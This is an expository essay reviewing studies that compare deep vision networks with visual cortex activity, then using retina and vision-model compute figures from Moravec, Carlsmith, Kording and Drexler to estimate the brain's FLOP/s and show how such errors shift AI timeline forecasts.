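Studies of people mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue. Researchers can use other people's brains as the reference for how well a network predicts this activity. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) calculated two such references in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, using scans of ten people watching short videos. They got the lower one by predicting one person's brain activity from another's, and the higher one by predicting each person's activity from the average of the other nine, which contains much less noise. A network can therefore match the lower reference and still leave a lot unexplained.

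A second measure, representational similarity analysis, uses no fitted weights. Researchers calculate how different the network's responses are for every pair of images or videos, do the same for the brain, and correlate the two sets of differences. The 102 test videos in the study by Höfling and colleagues make 5,151 pairs. The score rises if, for example, a cup and a mug produce similar responses in both the network and the brain, while a cup and a horse produce different ones.

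### From labelled pictures to unlabelled ones

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) found that networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted neural responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons more closely than one trained directly to predict their responses. These results suggested that the task of classifying objects had shaped the higher visual areas.

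*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 models and reached a similar conclusion. Models that performed better were more like IT in that their responses clustered more by object category. "Unsupervised" in the title means trained without labels.

Infants learn to see with far fewer labels than these networks needed. To address this, Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, used contrastive learning, which needs no labels. In a common form of this method, the computer makes two altered versions of a photograph, perhaps by cropping it in two places. Training then makes the network's features for the two versions more similar to each other and less similar to its features for other photographs. The resulting networks predicted responses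 in several areas of the ventral stream at least as well as the best label-trained networks did.

In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) found much the same when they compared such a network with human brains. The network's features also carried information about categories, although its training had used none.

Someone who accepted the 2014 inference could reply that IT's job is still to recognise objects, and that contrastive learning is a theory of how IT learns to do this from unlabelled experience. This is reasonable, but a network's score might then be evidence about how the cortex learns without settling what the adult cortex does.

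### Different objectives, similar scores

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) later made a much larger set of controlled comparisons, among 224 networks, in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. An earlier version of their paper, *Large Scale Benchmarking of Diverse Artificial Vision Models*, reports that networks with markedly different objectives or very different designs predicted brain activity about equally well when other factors stayed the same. Höfling and colleagues describe the variety of images a network has trained on, its "visual diet", as the factor that mattered most consistently in this work.

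Höfling and colleagues tested 47 networks on over a thousand three-second videos that their ten volunteers had also watched. V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of a video, had the highest overall scores. It scored slightly higher than two versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, and VGGT, which learns to work out a scene's three-dimensional structure from several views. Anyone who inferred the cortex's task from the best networks would have to choose between predicting what happens next, describing scenes and recovering their geometry, all of which vision might do.

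A network counted as effectively equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best one's 95% confidence interval. Most visual areas had several such networks. With only ten volunteers, small differences could have escaped notice. On predictions from weighted sums, the best networks also already matched or beat the lower brain-to-brain reference in almost every area, so this test could do little to distinguish them.

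Twenty-six of the 47 networks came from the Taskonomy collection. They share a basic design and were trained on the same 4 million pictures of indoor scenes, but differ in the task they learned, so comparing them should help isolate the effect of the task. All 26 scored below every other network, perhaps because they were trained only on indoor scenes. That explanation would fit the finding about variety.

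Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer an explanation for the similar scores. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or separate patterns of variation, in networks with different tasks, designs and training data. The dimensions that nearly all networks shared were the best match to human brains. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. What a network had learned specifically for its own task therefore contributed little to the match.

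According to the introduction to *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, it is unclear whether the shared dimensions reflect object categories or simpler properties such as edges and colours. This matters for the inference about tasks because almost any visual task would require representing edges and colours.

### Networks that have learned no task

A network can score well on similarity to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, without training. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared trained convolutional networks with an untrained one, whose connections still had their random starting values. On large images, the untrained network's similarity to human V1 was 0.031 higher (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.043) than that of the network trained by backpropagation, the standard method. On images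 of the small size used in training, the two networks' similarity to V1 did not differ.

A follow-up, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), made the comparison at eight points during training. As networks learned to classify small photographs, they matched V1 less closely but matched a higher area that responds to objects somewhat more closely.

Other studies have found that training helps slightly in V1. In *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), networks trained with labels predicted V1 only modestly better than networks with random connections, and hand-designed filters predicted it much better than the trained networks. These studies used different data and measures, so they do not settle whether training makes predictions of V1 slightly better or slightly worse.

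A network with random connections hasn't been trained on any task, so we can't infer V1's task from the network's good match to it. The match may come from the network's convolutional design. Gokce and Schrimpf found that more training helped least in V1 and V2 and most in IT, so the best place to look for signs of a task is further along the ventral stream. But in the study of untrained networks, the fMRI data from IT were too unreliable to tell any of the networks apart.

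### Captions against categories

In some experiments the training objective does make a clear difference. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans of eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs. Each photograph had five captions written by other people, and a language model turned these captions into embeddings, lists of 768 numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings. Weighted sums of these numbers predicted activity across much of the higher visual cortex, although the language model had received no pictures.

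Lists of the objects in each photograph did much worse than whole captions. So did a caption's verbs alone, and its nouns alone did much worse everywhere except in early visual areas. Word order hardly mattered, because the embeddings of scrambled and original captions had a correlation of 0.91. Whole captions therefore seem to do better because of the combined meaning of their words, not their grammar.

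Doerig and colleagues then trained networks on the photographs themselves. One group learned to produce the caption embedding for each picture, and the other learned to list the categories of objects in it. The two groups had the same design, pictures and random starting values, so only the objective differed. The caption-trained networks matched the brain better than the category-trained ones across a wide range of higher visual areas. They also matched it better than 12 of 13 well-known vision models in every higher region tested, and better than all 13 in most of them, even though they trained on about 48,000 photographs and most of the other models trained on at least a million.

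This is better evidence about objectives than a comparison of ready-made networks that differ in many ways. It counts against the idea that the visual cortex only sorts objects into categories. Category labels could be read out about as easily from the caption-trained networks as from the category-trained ones, but the category-trained networks contained less of the information in the captions. The caption objective seems to include the category objective and add to it.

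Captioning is still an unlikely candidate for the cortex's task. The volunteers may have described the pictures to themselves, since they had to remember whether they had seen each one before, and Doerig and colleagues could not rule this out. But Conwell, McMahon and colleagues report in *Monkey See, Model Knew* that language models also accurately predict the visual responses of monkeys, which can't describe pictures in words. A more likely explanation is that captions describe many of the things that matter in a scene, such as who is present and what they are doing, and that a visual system has to represent some of the same things whether or not the animal can talk.

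It is harder to explain why the objective mattered here but made so little difference in the larger comparisons. A good objective may mainly reduce the amount of data a network needs. Gokce and Schrimpf trained a small vision transformer with and without labels. It needed many more training steps with labels, but all the versions ended up matching the brain about equally well. With 48,000 photographs, a network may learn more per picture from a caption than from a list of categories. If so, the advantage might shrink with more photographs, though Doerig and colleagues did not test this.

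### Better networks, worse matches

If IT's task were to name objects, we might expect a network's match to IT to keep improving as it got better at naming them. Gokce and Schrimpf tested how far this goes by training over 600 networks from scratch under controlled conditions. They compared each network with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and also with primates' behaviour, by checking whether it confused the same objects. They fitted two curves to the results:

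neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

Here C is the compute used in training, in units of 1e13 FLOP, and a score of 1 is the best possible. The curves give these values:

| Training compute | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 1e19 FLOP | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1e21 FLOP | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 1e23 FLOP | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Ten thousand times as much compute adds only 0.05 to the neural score, which never exceeds 0.48 on this curve. The behavioural score keeps rising slowly and would reach 0.9 at about 1e32 FLOP, though Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the range they tested. Training without labels led to the same plateau. Evidently, networks can behave more like primates without becoming more like them internally. In Marr's terms, the two can become more similar at the computational level without becoming more similar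 at the algorithmic level.

Linsley and colleagues examined Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for models of vision. Predictions of IT improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, predictions got worse rather than levelling off. They then tested hundreds more networks from a standard library, using IT recordings that show how neurons respond to different parts of an image, and found the same pattern. Of these networks, 111 classified images as accurately as people. One released in 2023 was more accurate than people but matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

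This could mean that IT's task isn't naming objects, or that newer networks name objects by a different method. To test the second explanation, Linsley and colleagues asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. The most accurate networks relied on different parts, such as background textures and watermarks. The researchers then trained networks to classify the same pictures while relying on the parts people had highlighted. This significantly improved the networks' match to IT. The task was still to classify objects, so the improvement came from how the networks did it.

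The images a network trains on also affect how closely it resembles the brain. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) compared three copies of DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels. The copies had the same design and objective, and each trained on 10 million images, but one saw everyday photographs, one saw satellite images and one saw microscope images of cells. All three came to resemble human brains more as they trained, but the one trained on everyday photographs did so most, even in V1. Networks with different objectives can get the same brain-similarity score, and this result shows that networks with the same objective can get different ones.

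Raugel and colleagues also compared four sizes of the model. The smallest had 21 million parameters and an average correlation with brain activity of 0.096. The largest had 1.1 billion and a correlation of 0.107. These are raw correlations averaged over many parts of the brain, without a noise ceiling, so they can't show how close any of the models came to a perfect prediction. But the largest model was about fifty times the size of the smallest and needed much more compute to process a picture, yet it matched brain activity only slightly better. A forecaster could not use such scores to choose between the two amounts of compute.

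Raugel and colleagues found that the model came to match early visual areas quickly, and matched areas at the front of the brain only after much more training. The areas it matched last were the ones that grow most between infancy and adulthood. This resembles a child's development, but any system that builds complicated features out of simple ones would probably learn the simple ones first. They used only one family of models and leave open whether others would follow the same order.

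### What a good prediction is evidence for

A network's high score is evidence for one task over another only if that score is more likely when the cortex performs the first task than when it performs the second. Suppose a researcher thinks that naming objects, recovering three-dimensional structure and predicting video are equally likely to be the cortex's task, and a network trained to name objects then scores well. If the network had an 80% chance of scoring this well whichever of the three tasks the cortex performs, the researcher should still consider them equally likely. If the chance was 80% when the cortex names objects and 40% otherwise, the probability that naming is the cortex's task rises from one in three to one in two. The large comparisons suggest that the first case is closer to reality.

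The images researchers usually choose add to the difficulty, as Marr's cash register helps to show. Someone who doesn't know that the register adds prices might propose that it counts items. Fitted at £2 per item, this theory would predict ordinary shoppers' bills rather well, including new ones, because fuller baskets usually cost more. To disprove it, someone has to choose the baskets deliberately, for example by comparing twenty onions with one bottle of champagne.

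Things that appear together in photographs, such as cows and grass, tend to do so often. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them can therefore predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the cow itself. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues published a long criticism of these models in 2022, *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. Höfling and colleagues cite it when arguing that claims about brain-likeness usually rest on correlations, and that researchers rarely follow them up with rigorous causal tests.

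Another problem is that prediction scores give most weight to whatever varies most. *Representation Biases* explains that networks tend to represent some features much more strongly than others, often because those features are simpler, and that this can bias comparisons with brains. Suppose simple features account for 95% of the variation in a brain area's responses, and the feature a person uses to judge whether a chair will bear their weight accounts for 1%. A network without that feature could still score 99%, even though someone about to stand on the chair would need it.

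Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have defended a more hopeful idea, the contravariance principle. Harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that both solve a hard enough task should work in similar ways. If this is right, training networks on harder tasks should improve their match to the brain, as it did for years.

Höfling and colleagues think the recent reversal suggests that networks are now finding other solutions. They also suspect that the earlier agreement came mostly from general features of natural images, which any visual system would pick up, rather than from a shared solution to a particular task. Chen and Bonner's shared dimensions are consistent with this. If every hard visual task did lead to the same solution, a good match between a network and the cortex would show that the cortex had found that solution, but not which task had led it there.

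### Harder tests

The NeuroAI Turing Test, proposed in 2025, sets a clearer standard for success. A network passes if it resembles a brain as closely as one brain resembles another. Höfling and colleagues found that several of the networks they tested already pass in most brain areas on the easier measure, so they added a requirement about how each area relates to the others.

Activity in one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, the neighbouring area V2 a little less well, and more distant areas worse. Each area has its own profile of this kind, and the profiles are very similar from person to person. A layer of a network that really resembled V1 should have V1's profile. Here is an invented example:

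| | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area | Correlation with V1's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 in another brain | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Network A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Network B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.41 |

Both networks predict V1 equally well. But network B also predicts everything else, which V1 does not, so network B probably contains both simple and complex features, and a weighted sum can use whichever ones a given prediction requires.

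This test showed differences between networks that had seemed equivalent. No network's profile matched a brain area's as closely as another brain's did. The V-JEPA models, which had the highest overall scores on the ordinary measures, were no longer among the top candidates for most areas. Höfling and colleagues conclude that researchers should distinguish between a tool that predicts neurons' responses and a model of how the brain works, and that the usual scores may be enough only for the first.

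Even a network that passed would be better evidence about the cortex's algorithm than about its task, because networks with different objectives might both pass. Evidence about the task must come partly from changing what people do while they look. Every volunteer in the scans that Doerig and colleagues used had to report whether a photograph had appeared before. Doerig and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments with other tasks to find out which parts of the response depend on the person's goal. In 2025 no dataset of that size existed for any other task, so nobody could check whether the networks that best predict brain responses when someone remembers a picture of a cup also best predict them when someone reaches for a cup.

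## From a partly specified visual task to a whole-brain estimate

The functional method takes the compute used by a machine that does the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. If a program did everything that one thousandth of the brain does and needed 1e12 FLOP/s, the estimate for the whole brain would be 1e15 FLOP/s. This assumes that the program does the same work as that part, and that the rest of the brain does about as much work for its size. The retina comes closest to satisfying the first assumption because its task is unusually clear.

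### Scaling up from the retina

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, Meister, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, says that researchers can state the retina's function fairly unambiguously. It turns light into neural signals, does some initial processing on them, and supplies all of the brain's visual input. Experimenters can control exactly what light it receives, and they know that its output spikes are what matter. In the middle of the brain, they can't tell which features of the spikes are essential and which are incidental.

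Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treats the retina's output as a million detections of edges and movements, one for each fibre of the optic nerve, repeated ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

1e6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1e9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimates 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* reports that Pearlmutter thought Moravec's estimates of the computation needed for robot vision were likely accurate, given Moravec's expertise.

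Moravec's estimate of 1e14 instructions per second works out to only 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons. Moravec concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate is for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Modeling the retina's individual cells gives a much higher figure. An online discussion, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quotes a 1985 article in *Byte* magazine by John Stevens. He wrote that simulating one retinal nerve cell for a hundredth of a second meant solving about 500 simultaneous equations 100 times, which would take a Cray supercomputer at least several minutes. If the Cray ran at 1e8 FLOP/s and took three minutes, simulating one cell in real time would require about 2e12 FLOP/s, and simulating 10 million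 cells would require 2e19 FLOP/s. This is ten orders of magnitude more than Moravec's figure for the retina.

### Predicting the retina's spikes

More recent models fall between these two. They are artificial neural networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells, the neurons whose axons form the optic nerve. Carlsmith uses two of them in his report for Coefficient Giving.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network on salamander cells responding to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' responses, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the retina itself. The network needs about 2e10 FLOP to predict one cell for one second. But nearly all of this arithmetic is in layers that every cell can share, so predicting more cells adds little:

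| Cells predicted together | FLOP/s for the network | FLOP/s per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2e10 | 2e10 |
| 10 | 2e10 | 2e9 |
| 676 | 2.04e10 | 3e7 |
| 2,500 | 2.24e10 | 9e6 |

Carlsmith rounds the last figure to 1e7, which gives 1e13 FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells. He says he is unsure how many cells to assume. With ten cells, the same network would imply 2e15 FLOP/s.

Batty and colleagues (2017) used a recurrent network on primate cells and captured about 80% of the variance that a model could explain. Carlsmith estimates about 1e8 FLOP/s per cell, or 1e14 for the retina. He then scales all three retina estimates up to the brain in several ways:

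| Scaled by | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec (1e9) | From the convolutional network (1e13) | From the recurrent network (1e14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |

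The networks imply 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, while Moravec's figure implies 1e12 to 1e15. Even the ratio of the brain's mass to the retina's is uncertain, because Moravec puts the retina at 0.02 grams and Rahul Sarpeshkar puts it at 0.4 grams.

### Why the retina gives no single answer

The choice of scaling factor accounts for up to three orders of magnitude. The retina estimates themselves differ by more, four or five orders of magnitude. Moravec estimates the compute needed to detect edges and movement, whereas the networks have to predict when particular cells will fire.

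Moravec's description of the task leaves a lot out. The retina also anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash doesn't come, adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Carlsmith would still be somewhat surprised if these extra functions multiplied the computation by 10,000 or more.

He suspects that the networks use more arithmetic than the task needs. The salamander network takes in a 50 × 50 pixel black-and-white picture. EfficientNet-B2, which names the object in a photograph, takes in about 60 times as many numbers and uses half as many FLOP/s when it processes ten pictures a second. EfficientNet-B2 probably has to do some of what the retina does, such as finding edges, and much that the retina doesn't do.

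The spike-predicting networks could also be too small. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020*, Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina at Stanford, says that researchers are only somewhat close to reproducing the retina's neural code. A model must capture about 20 types of human ganglion cell and how the cells fire together. His laboratory had recorded 50 billion spikes from about 500,000 ganglion cells, but this may not be enough data, because showing a retina every possible stimulus would take lifetimes.

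Chichilnisky adds that it is hard to know when to stop refining a model, since a person might not notice its remaining errors. Researchers could test this with an artificial retina. If people saw equally well with two models, the one that needs less compute would be good enough. But according to Open Philanthropy, Meister thinks that people with the existing implants are functionally blind, and that the obstacle is connecting electrodes to the right nerve fibres. Researchers can't run the comparison until engineers solve that problem.

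The next step extends the estimate from the retina to the rest of the brain. Meister sees nothing particularly simple about the retina, which probably has a hundred cell types, and he is sympathetic to using it to set an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain. He expects human-level AI to need less computation, because it can use methods better suited to silicon. But the retina learns less than most of the brain, and its signals flow almost entirely in one direction, so a cortical circuit of the same size might need more computation to cover learning and feedback. Carlsmith takes the network estimates as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than the 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s he gets from counting its parts.

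### A formula for vision

The visual cortex is much larger than the retina, so the multiplication needed to reach the whole brain is smaller. But we know less about what it does. The estimate can be written as

F = c × r ÷ (p × v),

where F is the FLOP/s for the whole brain, c is the FLOP a network uses for one image, r is the number of images per second, p is the share of the brain's visual work that the network captures, and v is the share of the brain that does visual work.

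Suppose c is 1e10, r is 10 and v is 0.2. The network uses 1e11 FLOP/s, and the answer depends on p:

| Share of visual work captured (p) | Whole-brain estimate (F) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5e11 FLOP/s |
| 0.01 | 5e13 FLOP/s |
| 0.0001 | 5e15 FLOP/s |

A forecaster who thinks vision is mainly naming objects will choose a p near 1. Someone who thinks, as Kate Storrs does, that naming the main object is a tiny portion of vision might choose 0.0001. They could agree about the network and the anatomy and still differ by a factor of 10,000.

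The other inputs are uncertain too. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* makes a similar calculation with CoAtNet-7, a larger classifier that uses 2.6e12 FLOP per image. It compares the classifier with V1 alone, which has about 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and in effect sets p at 1:

2.6e12 × 10 × (86e9 ÷ 280e6) ≈ 8e15 FLOP/s.

EfficientNet-B2 needs about 1e9 FLOP per image, which gives only 3e12 in the same calculation. CoAtNet-7 is more accurate, but both networks sort photographs into categories, so most of this 2,600-fold difference comes from the choice of algorithm and the standard of accuracy. The count also depends on the hardware. Carlsmith cites a chip company's claim that 50% to 98% of a network's multiplications are wasted on ordinary chips, so the useful arithmetic could be as little as a fiftieth of the count.

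The CoAtNet-7 estimate starts from an assumption that its writer came to doubt, and the writer considered not publishing it. The eye has about 120 million rods, the cells used in dim light, while the classifier's input is about a quarter of a million pixels. The brain also combines successive glances into one scene, builds something like a three-dimensional model, and tracks changes in the scene. No algorithm the writer knew of came close to human performance at these tasks.

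### Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex

Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2 at ten images per second, which takes 1e10 FLOP/s. The network is about 95% accurate when it can give five labels for each image and only one has to be right. At least one person has scored 94.9% on this test.

He doubts that this makes the network as good as a person. When researchers tested image classifiers on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs made to be less predictable, their performance fell by 40 to 45%. In another experiment, networks beat people by more than 5% on ordinary pictures shown for a fifth of a second, but people generally did better once the researchers had altered the pictures. Carlsmith therefore multiplies the network's FLOP/s by a factor for reaching fully human-level classification:

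- A factor of 10 roughly covers the difference between the network's 150,000 input values and the million ganglion cells that carry signals from the eye.
- A factor of 100 is about the extra computation needed to run BiT-L, a larger network that copes better with ObjectNet. It still failed to include the right label among its five guesses about a fifth of the time.
- A factor of 1,000 allows for further improvements. Carlsmith says he basically pulled this number out of thin air.

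He assumes that the visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, though he could find no good count for the whole of it. A 1995 estimate gives human V1 about 300 million neurons, but counts in chimpanzees suggest that the human figure could be several times higher. One count was 675 million neurons for a chimpanzee's entire V1, and another was 737 million for one half.

The last input is the share of its capacity that the visual cortex uses for something like image classification. Carlsmith tries 10%, 1%, and 1% of V1 alone:

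| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s after the factor for human-level classification | 1e11 | 1e12 | 1e13 |
| Share of visual cortex used | 10% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Share of the whole brain | 0.1% to 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.03% |
| Whole-brain estimate | 1e13 to 1e14 | 1e15 to 1e16 | 3e16 to 3e17 |

The whole range covers about four and a half orders of magnitude. Two come from the factor for human-level classification, one and a half from the share of visual cortex used, and one from the neuron count. Better anatomical data could therefore remove less than a quarter of the spread. The rest comes from uncertainty about what the visual cortex does and how well a machine must do it.

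These results overlap with the range Carlsmith gets by counting the brain's parts, but he chose the inputs himself and calls them very made-up. To get well above 1e17 FLOP/s, someone would have to believe that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the computation needed to replace 1% of V1. He takes this as weak evidence that 1e17 is not far too low as an upper estimate.

### What share of vision does a classifier capture?

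One might hope to measure p from recordings. Carlsmith makes a loose attempt with data from 307 neurons in monkey V1. In about half of them, the picture on the screen explained an appreciable part of the variation in firing, about 28% on average. Networks trained to recognise objects could predict roughly half of that:

0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.07.

By this calculation, a classifier captures at least 7% of what V1 does. But variation in activity is a poor measure of how much work a system does. Konrad Kording told Open Philanthropy that you can explain half of the variance in the activity of your computer's transistors just by knowing that the computer is off at night. He suggests that some V1 neurons might stay silent until certain features of an image trigger a particular kind of analysis, though researchers assume these neurons only detect edges.

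The share of the visual cortex's work that a classifier does may not be a meaningful quantity. Carlsmith raises a similar problem by asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Both help to move a load, but a wheelbarrow can't climb a bank or step over a log, and it isn't obvious that even "at least a millionth" is a sensible answer.

Even a correct estimate of a task's share of vision's abilities would not establish its share of vision's computation. Suppose a network uses 1e10 FLOP to extract features from an image and another 1e7 to name the object from those features. If 999 other visual tasks can use the same features, and each also needs another 1e7 FLOP, all 1,000 tasks together take 2e10 FLOP. A forecaster who treated naming objects as one task in a thousand and set p at 0.001 would estimate 1e13 FLOP, which is 500 times too high. If each task needed its own 1e10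 FLOP of feature extraction, 1e13 would be right. Even 1e13 could be too low if one of the tasks needed much better features than naming objects does.

The salamander network shares so much computation between cells that predicting 2,500 of them took only about 12% more computation than predicting one. Those cells all have rather similar functions, however. Naming one object in an image and locating every object in it are less alike. EfficientDet-D7, an efficient network for locating objects, uses 3e11 FLOP per image, or 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Some of the increase comes from higher image resolution, since EfficientDet-D7 takes in images of 1,536 × 1,536 pixels, which is 35 times as many pixels as the 260 × 260 images EfficientNet-B2 uses. If computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the harder task and the higher accuracy account for the remaining factor of about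 nine.

DINOv3, the 2025 vision model that Raugel and colleagues compared with human brains, is a better test because developers can use one copy of it for many tasks, including naming objects, outlining them and estimating depth. If the model divides a picture into 256 patches, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per patch, the largest version in that comparison, with 1.1 billion parameters, needs

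2 × 1.1e9 × 256 ≈ 6e11 FLOP per image.

The smallest needs about 1e10 FLOP. The general features therefore take between about ten and 600 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2, depending on how good they have to be. Further tasks that can use those features can add very little. For example, a final layer that turns 1,500 features into scores for 1,000 labels takes only 3 million FLOP.

This favours sharing, at least for tasks that start from a single still picture. The largest version uses 6e12 FLOP/s at ten images a second. If the model did everything the visual cortex does, Carlsmith's figure of 1% to 10% for the visual cortex's share of the brain would give a whole-brain estimate of 6e13 to 6e14 FLOP/s. But the model does not learn from what it sees during use or guide a hand to a cup. These abilities might need only small additions to the model, or they might account for most of the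 computation.

### Kording's argument from half the brain

Kording proposes a low estimate that depends less on the exact shares of the brain devoted to different tasks. He told Open Philanthropy that the brain devotes roughly half its hardware to vision, judging from diagrams by the neuroscientist David Van Essen. Computers can already do much of what vision involves, such as detecting objects and dividing up scenes, with very modest computing power. If half the brain's work takes so little computing power, perhaps the other half isn't particularly difficult either, and hardware available in 2019 could do all of it.

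His figure of one half is far above Carlsmith's 1% to 10%. The two figures may describe different quantities, because Carlsmith counts neurons, and most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. Raising v from 1% to 50% lowers F by a factor of 50, which is smaller than the factor between the lowest and highest plausible values of p.

Kording also points out that people once regarded multiplying large numbers and playing chess as strong signs of intelligence, but both turned out to be fairly easy with the right hardware. The same could happen to tasks that now look hard.

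The weak point is inferring the compute for half the brain from the compute for "a lot of vision". Suppose machines can do 90% of the things on a list of visual abilities with 1e11 FLOP/s, but the remaining 10% need 1e15. Vision as a whole then needs about 1e15, which the figure for the first 90% would not have predicted. Kording acknowledges that vision might be easier than other tasks, such as high-level decisions. He also says learning may be the main computational burden, because the brain may have to update itself every second or even every few milliseconds. Elsewhere in the conversation, he estimates that learning takes about as much computation as processing, which would only double the total.

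### Drexler's comparisons with speech and translation

Vision is not the only function that machines share with brains. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, compares several AI systems with the portions of the brain that might do similar work. Carlsmith lists two of his comparisons beside one that Ray Kurzweil made in 2005:

| Task | FLOP/s of the artificial system | Assumed share of the brain | Whole-brain estimate |
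|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech (Drexler) | 1e9 | more than 0.1% | 1e12 |
| Translating one sentence per second (Drexler) | 1e11 | 1% | 1e13 |
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil) | 1e11 | 0.1% | 1e14 |

Drexler concludes from comparisons like these that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s probably has at least ten times the brain's capacity. He separates running a system from training it. Training may take a lot of compute, but that compute can be spread over any number of copies.

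The agreement between the speech and translation estimates gives some support to Drexler's conclusion, since they come from different systems and differ by only a factor of ten. But in both cases, the system may do only part of what the brain region does. The speech system, Deep Speech 2, came close to or exceeded human accuracy at transcribing English and Mandarin. A person listening to a friend also notices sarcasm, recognises the voice, and can follow it across a noisy room. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* gives this last ability as a reason to think that machines had not yet matched human hearing. If transcription uses only a hundredth of the brain region Drexler has in mind, his estimate rises from 1e12 to 1e14.

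The estimate also depends on the speed the machine must match. Few human translators could keep up a sentence every second. A machine that only had to match a person who takes ten seconds per sentence would need a tenth of the FLOP/s, and the estimate for the brain would fall to 1e12. Kurzweil's comparison is another reason for caution. Locating a sound seems simpler than transcribing speech, yet it leads to an estimate 100 times higher with about the same assumed share of the brain. The difference must come partly from how efficiently programmers wrote the two systems.

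### Turning an error into years

An error of several orders of magnitude need not move a forecast by decades, because computing power for training has grown so fast. If a forecast assumes that training compute grows fivefold every year, and that the amount needed rises in proportion to F, then a tenfold error in F moves the date by

log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.4 years.

| Source of the difference | Orders of magnitude | Shift in the date |
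|---|---|---|
| Changing p from 1 to 0.01 | 2 | 2.9 years |
| Carlsmith's range from the visual cortex | 4.5 | 6.4 years |
| All the retina estimates | 8 | 11.4 years |

The shift is larger if growth slows. If compute only doubles each year, one order of magnitude moves the date by 3.3 years, and the retina estimates alone would spread the date over almost 27 years. The shift is also larger if training compute rises more than proportionally with F. In the three of Cotra's anchors where an error in F counts twice, a tenfold increase in F could mean 100 times as much training compute, so each order of magnitude would move the date by 2.9 years even with fivefold annual growth.

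### Brain estimates in AI forecasts

In an early version of his forecast, Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by neuron count instead of volume and got 1e13 operations per second. *Robot Predictions Evolution* explains that he then used the falling price of computing to predict that a $10,000 computer would reach this speed by about 2020 or 2030. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, from 1998, also combined estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

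Moravec's hardware forecast did well. The $10,000 V100 chip was fast enough for either of his brain estimates, but no program running on a V100 in 2020 could do everything a person does. Either the brain estimates were too low or the necessary training and software were missing, and we can't determine which from the forecast's success with chip prices.

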